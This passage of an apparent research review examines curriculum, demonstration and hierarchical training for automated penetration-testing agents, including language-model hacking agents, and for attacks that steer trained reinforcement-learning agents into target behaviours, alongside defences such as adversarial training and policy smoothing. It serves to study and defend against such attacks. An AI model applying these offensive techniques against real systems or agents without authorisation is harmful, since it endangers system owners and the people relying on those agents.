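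The researchers added demonstrations to two learning algorithms and trained each attacker for 200,000 episodes. One was A3C, which the existing tool DeepExploit already used. With demonstrations, A3C gained full control of the machine 75.7% more often during training and took 46.1% less time to exploit all 11 vulnerable services the attackers could reach. The other algorithm was 17.1% faster than DeepExploit without demonstrations and 55.7% faster with them, so demonstrations nearly halved the time for both algorithms.

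All four attackers' rewards levelled off after about 150,000 episodes, with or without demonstrations, but the attackers with demonstrations levelled off at higher rewards. More demonstrations helped up to about 55,000 pairs of situations and actions. Beyond that, the attacker needed more time for little improvement.

Demonstrations of this kind can't solve a cold start, because some attacker has to succeed before there is anything to record. Chen and colleagues also didn't count the time spent training the attackers that supplied the demonstrations. A small simulated network had only one best path, so they copied it to get more data. This in effect showed the attacker the answer, so its success there is weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar network.

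More recent systems learn from human demonstrations. *Pentest-R1* (2025) trains a language model first on expert walkthroughs and then by reinforcement learning in an interactive environment. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists Cipher, a seven-billion-parameter model that matched a model ten times its size after training on 300 write-ups of practice break-ins. It also lists Incalmo, in which a language model makes the plan and specialist agents carry it out. The planner's instructions are much like macro actions, since each one stands for many smaller steps.

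Language models have also learned a lot about hacking before anyone trains them for it, so they need less exploration. On Metasploitable 2, the agent in *APT-Agent* (2026) succeeded in 84.29% of attempts across seven vulnerable services, compared with 18.57% for PentestGPT, an earlier system. We can't compare these rates directly with the 2022 results, which counted successes during training. Metasploitable 2 is also a well-known practice machine, so the language model's training data probably included material about it.

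### Hierarchy and staging in the same networks

*DYNAS* (Hassan, Islam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how these methods compare with a curriculum. Its attacker has a manager, which chooses one of eight subgoals and can keep it for several steps, and a worker, which chooses a machine and an action to suit the subgoal. The attacker learned the subgoals from its rewards, without the researchers defining them. The researchers compared it with three flat attackers, which choose each action directly.

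The networks had more than 80 machines, around 40 of them valuable. Their defences included an intrusion detector that responded to suspicious activity, and scans sometimes gave wrong results. Some attackers faced all the defences from the start, while others faced none for the first 30% of training, weak ones for the next 30% and full ones for the rest. Every attacker followed the same overall training schedule, and the researchers tested them all against full defences.

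The table gives the average number of valuable machines captured on four versions of the network. For the flat attackers, it shows the best of the three.

| Network | Flat, no curriculum | Hierarchical, no curriculum | Flat, curriculum | Hierarchical, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 2.24 | 24.95 | 25.56 | 25.72 |
| Dynamic | 2.15 | 29.59 | 29.80 | 30.37 |
| VarA | 0.00 | 13.73 | 18.46 | 19.62 |
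| VarB | 0.00 | 9.39 | 14.52 | 14.93 |

Without a curriculum, the flat attackers captured almost nothing. Adding either the hierarchy or the curriculum was enough to overcome this, and the curriculum helped considerably more on VarA and VarB. Using both gave the best results on all four networks, but the hierarchy added little once there was a curriculum. The curriculum also made the hierarchical attacker faster, cutting its average from the full 400 steps to between 113 and 249.

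The hierarchy may not be the only reason the attacker succeeded without a curriculum, because the attacker also had a memory and its manager received a summary of how close the intrusion detector was to responding. Hassan and colleagues didn't test these features separately, and they give one figure for each combination, with no range across random seeds. The missing range hardly matters when comparing 2 machines with 25, but the differences between the last two columns may be due to chance.

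A further test suggests that much of the curriculum's benefit came from starting the attackers' training without an intrusion detector. One flat attacker trained entirely without the detector captured 30.59 machines on the Dynamic network when the detector was on, slightly more than after the full curriculum, but it took about 356 steps instead of 117. On VarA, it captured only 10.53 machines, compared with 18.46 after the curriculum, so practice against the defences mattered more there.

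This is strong evidence that a curriculum can make training succeed for an attacker with a large set of actions when it would otherwise fail. However, the curriculum makes the defences progressively stronger, so it is closer to training against a sequence of victims than to splitting a target behaviour.

### A curriculum without retraining

*CurriculumPT* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) applies a curriculum to a group of language-model agents whose parameters never change. The agents try to exploit known vulnerabilities in a test environment and write notes on what worked and what failed. When they start a new task, they look up notes on similar ones. Skills therefore transfer only through these notes.

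The researchers scored each task's difficulty from 0 to 1:

$$D = 0.3\,AC + 0.2\,UI + 0.2\,PR + 0.3\,ES$$

The four terms measure how complex the attack is, whether it needs a user to take part, what access it requires beforehand and how many steps it takes. Tasks below 0.4 count as simple, and tasks at 0.7 or above count as complex. The agents move to the next level when they succeed often enough, for example in 80% of tasks.

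To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed the curriculum, the notes or both. Without the curriculum, the agents met the same kinds of task in random order. The table gives success rates on 30 tasks the agents hadn't practised.

| | Simple | Medium | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum and notes | 100% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Curriculum only | 86.7% | 60.0% | 43.3% |
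| Notes only | 80.0% | 58.3% | 40.0% |
| Neither | 73.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |

If these figures are right, the order of tasks matters even when the agents keep notes on everything. This is plausibly because agents starting with hard tasks mostly fail, so their early notes are less useful.

But the figures don't fit the description of the experiment. There were ten tasks at each level, and each version of the system attempted each task once, so every success rate should be a multiple of 10%, but half of them aren't. *CurriculumPT* also gives two different success rates for the full system on a separate set of 15 tasks, 66.7% and 60.0%. On that set, three earlier systems that used the same language model scored between 24% and 42%. The full system is probably better than those, but the size of the curriculum's contribution is uncertain.

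### What each method needs and what it can hide

Splitting a target behaviour into stages requires some knowledge of the target, such as which parts the attacker can learn separately and in what order. Grouping states or actions requires some knowledge of the environment, such as which cells behave alike. Yang and Liu note that hierarchical methods need considerable expert knowledge to find the right abstractions. Bector's trained model and the learned subgoals of Hassan and colleagues reduce this need, but learning an abstraction requires data. Numbering the actions, as Tran and colleagues did, requires almost no knowledge. Using demonstrations requires at least one earlier success.

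The methods also fail differently. A poor curriculum may waste time or teach bad habits, but its final stage is still the real task, so the attacker has some chance to recover. A fixed abstraction sets a permanent limit. If $\Sigma_M$ is the set of strategies that use only macro actions, and $\Sigma$ is the set of all strategies, then

$$\max_{\sigma \in \Sigma_M} J(\sigma) \;\leq\; \max_{\sigma \in \Sigma} J(\sigma)$$

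where $J$ is the attacker's expected return. When an attacker with macro actions fails, its developers can't tell from the failure alone whether the victim is secure or the attack simply lies outside $\Sigma_M$.

An abstraction can also make an attack look better than it is. Suppose an attacker counts a region as controlled when the victim makes the desired move in most of its cells. If the victim does so in 60 of the 100 cells in every region, accuracy is 100% by region but 60% by cell. Researchers should therefore measure success on the original states, even if the attacker never sees them.

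Simulators are themselves abstractions. Tran and colleagues deliberately left out the usual mathematical treatment of hidden information to study their method in isolation. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a long-standing criticism that such simplification is unrealistic because gathering information is central to a penetration tester's job. An attacker trained in such a simulator may never learn to check whether what it has found is true.

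In principle, abstraction and staging work well together. On the 50 by 50 grid, an attacker could first learn a few target states by changing whole regions, then add more target states, and control single cells only near the end. It could also turn each learned skill into a macro action. A target path with three segments would then require only three choices in the right order, if the skills still worked when combined. If they didn't, the attacker would again need access to the elementary actions, which the Minecraft agent had.

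## Using staged attacks to train more robust agents

A curriculum can also help the agent under attack. Developers often make an agent more robust by attacking it during training, and they can start with weak attacks and strengthen them as the agent learns to resist them. As in environment poisoning, the agent is attacked while it is still learning, but here its developers control the attacks and want it to learn to withstand them.

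### When the attacker is too strong

In the video game Pong, the first player to score 21 points wins. If an attack is so strong that the agent loses 21–0 whatever it does, the agent faces a cold start. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem in a sparse-reward task where a moving cart has to swing a pole upright. Agents that faced a full-strength attacker from the start did notably poorly.

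A curriculum for the defended agent starts with a tight limit on the attacker and then loosens it. This is the reverse of an attacker's curriculum, because whatever makes the attacker's task easier makes the agent's task harder. (When Yun and colleagues hardened a language model between rounds, they did it to push the attacker towards new attacks.) An attacker's curriculum has worked if the final attacker beats a strong victim, but a defended agent's curriculum has worked only if the agent also resists attackers it never faced in training.

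### Raising the limit step by step

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) trained agents to play four Atari games while an attack altered the images they saw. The attack could change each pixel's brightness by at most $\epsilon$, a fraction of the full range. An $\epsilon$ of 5/255 allows changes of about 2%, and 25/255 allows about 10%. The researchers calculated harmful changes from the agent's own network, so they didn't need to train an attacker.

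The obvious curriculum raises the limit by 1/255 at a time and trains the agent once at each level. Wu and Vorobeychik made two changes to it. They trained the agent several times at each level, always starting from the best model so far, and kept the model with the highest score:

$$V = R_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{\epsilon_i} + R_{\epsilon_{i-1}}\right)$$

Here $R_0$ is the agent's reward without an attack, and the other two terms are its rewards under attack at the current and previous limits. The score includes $R_0$ because agents that played well without an attack were more stable in later stages. The other change lets the algorithm skip levels. After each level, it tests the agent against higher limits and can jump to the lowest one at which the attack still defeats the agent.

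Repeated runs help because a bad result at one level spoils all the later ones. If each run has an 80% chance of going well, an agent that trains once at each of 22 levels has less than a 1% chance of avoiding a bad run. If researchers keep the best of three runs at each level, the chance of getting a good run at every level rises to about 84%.

The table shows average game scores under the strongest attack in each game, with an ordinary agent's scores without an attack for comparison.

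| | Pong (25/255) | Freeway (20/255) | BankHeist (15/255) | RoadRunner (15/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no attack | 21.0 | 33.9 | 1,325.5 | 43,390 |
| Plain curriculum | −21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Repeated runs | 21.0 | 17.4 | 250.5 | 6,335 |
| Repeated runs and skipping | 20.9 | 20.8 | 586.5 | 1,195 |

The plain curriculum failed completely in all four games, and training at a single fixed limit did little or no better. In Pong, both new versions were almost perfect at a limit of 25/255, while the best earlier method could tolerate only 5/255, according to Wu and Vorobeychik. However, that method used a different learning algorithm, and the earlier agent most like theirs already scored −17.7 at 5/255.

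The methods didn't all get the same amount of training. Each run lasted 4.5 million frames. In Pong, Wu and Vorobeychik used 66 runs without skipping, about 19 with skipping, and one for training at a fixed limit. The plain curriculum needed 25 runs to get from 0 to 25/255, so extra training can't explain why the version with skipping beat it. The starting point might explain some of the difference, because the plain curriculum started from an ordinary agent, while the others started from an agent that already resisted attacks up to 3/255.

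Skipping roughly halved the number of runs across the four games. It also improved scores under the strongest attack in Freeway and BankHeist, but lowered them in RoadRunner. With PPO, one run per level was enough, and in the game FruitBot ordinary adversarial training also worked well. The need for repeated runs therefore depends on how unstable the algorithm is.

Later defences have taken other approaches. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2026) lists some that guarantee a minimum reward under attack and others that use diffusion models to clean up altered observations before the agent acts on them. The paper also points out that most research assumes an attacker that only tries to lower the agent's reward, as in the Atari experiments.

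### Limiting the attacker's skill instead of its strength

In Reddi and colleagues' experiments, the attacker is a learning agent that pushes a simulated robot around. A 2017 method called RARL trains the robot and the attacker in turns, with the attacker at full strength throughout. Reddi and colleagues' method, QARL, makes the attacker less rational at first, so that it often chooses a poor push. It approximates an attacker that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

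$$\nu(a|s) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{J(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $J(s,a)$ is the return the robot can expect after that action, and $\alpha$ is a number called the temperature. Suppose the attacker has two possible pushes, one of which costs the robot one point more than the other. At a temperature of 10, the attacker picks the more harmful push 52% of the time, which is almost random. At a temperature of 1 it does so 73% of the time, and at 0.1 almost always.

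The algorithm repeats a cycle. It draws several temperatures from a probability distribution $p$, trains the attacker at those temperatures, and then trains the robot against it. Finally, it moves the distribution towards $p^*$, which is concentrated near zero and represents a fully rational attacker:

$$\min_{p} \; D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim p}[J(\alpha)] \geq \xi, \quad D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}) \leq \eta$$

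$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ, and $J(\alpha)$ is the robot's return against an attacker with temperature $\alpha$. The first condition keeps the robot's average return above a threshold $\xi$, so the attacker gets more rational only as fast as the robot can handle. The second prevents sudden jumps.

Reddi and colleagues also applied this scheme to the attacker's force. Their Force Curriculum caps the force at a low level and raises the cap as the robot improves. They compared both methods with RARL and two other methods on 15 simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds each. After training, they froze each robot and trained a new attacker against it. They also tested the robots without an attacker under altered conditions, such as a different mass or more friction. The table compares the results with those of a robot that trained without any attacker.

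| Method | Attacker early in training | Against a new attacker | Altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | Full strength | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with noise to escape local optima | Full strength | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Curriculum Adversarial Training | Weak, with a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum | Weak, adjusted to the robot's progress | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | Irrational, adjusted to the robot's progress | +4.2% | +48.7% |

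Only QARL's robots did better against a new attacker than robots trained without an attacker, and their advantage was small. Both curricula that limited force did worse than RARL, which had no curriculum, so starting with a weak attacker isn't always enough. QARL may have done better because an irrational attacker still pushes hard, but in poorly chosen directions, so the robot gets used to strong forces before it faces well-aimed ones.

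In another test, a four-legged robot had to walk through a maze while the attacker blew wind at it. RARL's robot settled on a poor strategy. QARL's robot learned to anchor itself with one leg while walking with the others, and could withstand wind four times as strong as in training. The Force Curriculum's robot sometimes managed this too.

### Steering an agent that has finished training

An attacker might want to make a self-driving car pass a particular shop rather than crash. Training the car against attacks designed only to lower its reward may not prepare it for this, because a small detour could reduce the reward only slightly.

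Bai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RAT*, trained attackers to impose target behaviours on simulated robot arms by slightly altering what they observed. The victims had finished training and learned nothing from the attack. To define the target, a person compares pairs of short recordings and chooses the better one each time. A separate agent, the intention policy $\pi_\theta$, learns to behave as the person prefers, and the attacker then tries to make the victim act like it. The attacker minimises

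$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,h(s)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tilde{\pi}(\cdot|s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)\right]$$

where $\tilde{\pi}$ is the victim's policy under attack and $h(s)$ is a learned weight that is larger in states that matter more to the attack. In the experiments, a program made the comparisons and was always right, which real people wouldn't be.

In four tasks, RAT's attacker tried to make the arm take an object to the wrong place, and succeeded 82% of the time on average. In four others, it tried to make the arm do the opposite of what it had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it, and succeeded 97% of the time. SA-RL, an earlier method that trains the attacker on rewards alone, scored 18% and 23% with the same preference data. With the true reward for the target behaviour, SA-RL scored 75% and 40%, so much of RAT's advantage in the first group came from handling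 learned preferences better.

The intention policy gives the attacker a target action in every state, so the attacker doesn't have to discover the whole behaviour from rewards. Without it, RAT's success rate on four tasks fell from 81–99% to 0–22%, while removing the weights made much less difference. An intention policy is an alternative to a curriculum when the attacker can first train another agent to show the target behaviour.

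Yamabe and colleagues' behaviour imitation attack works with less access to the victim. RAT needs the victim's network, but this attacker needs to see only the victim's observations and actions, and one version doesn't need the actions. The attacker replaces each true state $s$ with a false one, $\hat{s}$, according to its policy $\nu$, so the victim's behaviour becomes

$$\tilde{\pi}(a|s) = \sum_{\hat{s}} \nu(\hat{s}|s)\, \pi(a|\hat{s})$$

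As in *GAIL-PT*, the attacker learns to fool a discriminator, which here compares the victim's behaviour with 20 recorded episodes of the target behaviour. Four episodes worked almost as well.

Across ten tasks in which the victim had to do the opposite of what it had learned, the attack succeeded in 58% of episodes on average, or 55% when it couldn't see the victim's actions. SA-RL also scored 58%, but only because it received the target task's reward function. Success varied widely between tasks. The behaviour imitation attack always made the victim close a drawer, but no attacker made one open a drawer. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that the hardest targets were too unlike the victim's normal behaviour.

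An easier target didn't help by itself, though this looks like a good case for intermediate targets. With recordings from an agent only partly trained to open a window, the attack earned about the same reward as with expert recordings. Yamabe and colleagues didn't train one attacker on a series of such targets, so the experiment doesn't test a curriculum.

The attack also worked poorly on victims that see images. In a small maze, it raised the victim's reward to 0.94 out of a possible 0.96 when the victim observed coordinates, but only to 0.48 when it observed images. The attacker must choose far more numbers to alter an image, but the limit on each change was also much tighter, so the larger action space may not explain the whole difference.

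### Making the agent less sensitive

The defender doesn't know which behaviour an attacker will try to impose, so it can't train against that attack in advance. It can instead teach the agent to act almost the same way when its observations change slightly, an approach called policy smoothing. Yamabe and colleagues proved that this limits what any such attacker can gain:

$$G^2 \leq C \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t) \,\|\, \tilde{\pi}(\cdot|s_t)\big)\right]$$

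$G$ is the extra return the attacker gets by interfering, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the discount factor $\gamma$ and the attacker's largest possible reward. The sum measures how much the attack changes the victim's action probabilities at each step of a normal episode.

The factor $\gamma^t$ makes early steps count most. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a change at step 100 counts about 37% as much as one at the start, and a change at step 300 counts about 5%. An early wrong turn can affect everything that follows, while a late one affects only the end. Yamabe and colleagues' defence, time-discounted robust training, therefore penalises sensitivity most at the start of each episode and less later on. (It isn't a curriculum, since the discount applies to steps within an episode, not to stages of training.)

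A weakness of the argument is that the bound discounts the attacker's later rewards, so it fits an attacker that benefits from controlling the victim early. An attacker whose only goal is to make a car crash at the end of its journey may not benefit from controlling the early steps.

The table averages the full results of Yamabe and colleagues over the ten tasks. The last column gives the reward for the target behaviour under the most successful attack on each task, so a lower number means a better defence.

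| Defence | Normal reward | Strongest attack's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,545 | 3,234 |
| Adversarial training (ATLA) | 4,543 | 2,860 |
| Uniform smoothing | 3,510 | 765 |
| Time-discounted smoothing | 4,244 | 1,500 |

ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and training an attacker that lowers the agent's reward, did little to stop attacks with other goals. Uniform smoothing stopped most of them but lowered the agent's normal reward by 23%. Time-discounted smoothing reduced that loss to 7%. Most of the remaining loss came from one task, unlocking a door, in which the agent lost 41% of its normal reward. The paper's headline 28.2% improvement in normal reward is relative to uniform smoothing, not to an undefended agent.

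Time-discounted smoothing provided less protection on average, mainly because of two tasks. Attackers could still make the victim close a drawer almost perfectly, even when the researchers increased the penalty. In a handle-pressing task, the full results list one attack with a reward of 4,067, although the paper's summary gives 1,928 as the highest. If 4,067 is correct, the defence largely failed there too. On the other eight tasks, the two kinds of smoothing gave similar protection.

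Bai and colleagues took a more direct approach and used RAT's attacks in training. On four tasks, their best agents earned average rewards of 615 to 2,052 under attack, more than agents trained with earlier methods. But undefended agents in Yamabe and colleagues' experiments earned about 3,800 to 4,800 on the same tasks without attacks, which suggests that Bai and colleagues' agents still lost most of their performance under attack.

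### Attackers trained by curriculum

None of these experiments tested a defence against an attacker trained with a curriculum. Wu and Vorobeychik calculated their attacks from the agent's network. Reddi et al. trained each new attacker directly against the finished robot, and Bai et al. and Yamabe et al. also trained their attackers directly on the victims they tested.

A failed attack can mean that the victim is robust or that the attacker didn't learn properly. Yamabe and colleagues note that training for the behaviour imitation attack may fail or collapse against very robust victims, while attackers with a reward function can keep learning. Attackers trained in stages have also got past defences in other fields. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded against a hardened language model, and Wang and colleagues' attacker, after some further training, beat a retrained KataGo.

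Staged defences could even make such attacks easier to train, because Wu and Vorobeychik's method produces a victim of intermediate strength at every level. Time-discounted training can also produce them if researchers vary the penalty strength, $\lambda$. When the target behaviour was closing a window, the strongest attack earned 4,505 against an undefended agent, 1,853 at $\lambda = 0.03$, 712 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 482 at $\lambda = 0.3$. Researchers could train one attacker against these agents in order, and compare it with another trained for the same total time against only the last.

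The bound on the attacker's gain applies no matter how the attacker was trained, so a curriculum can't help the attacker if smoothing has made the bound small enough. But Yamabe and colleagues don't report how small the bound is for their trained agents, and they acknowledge that their defence has no certified guarantee.
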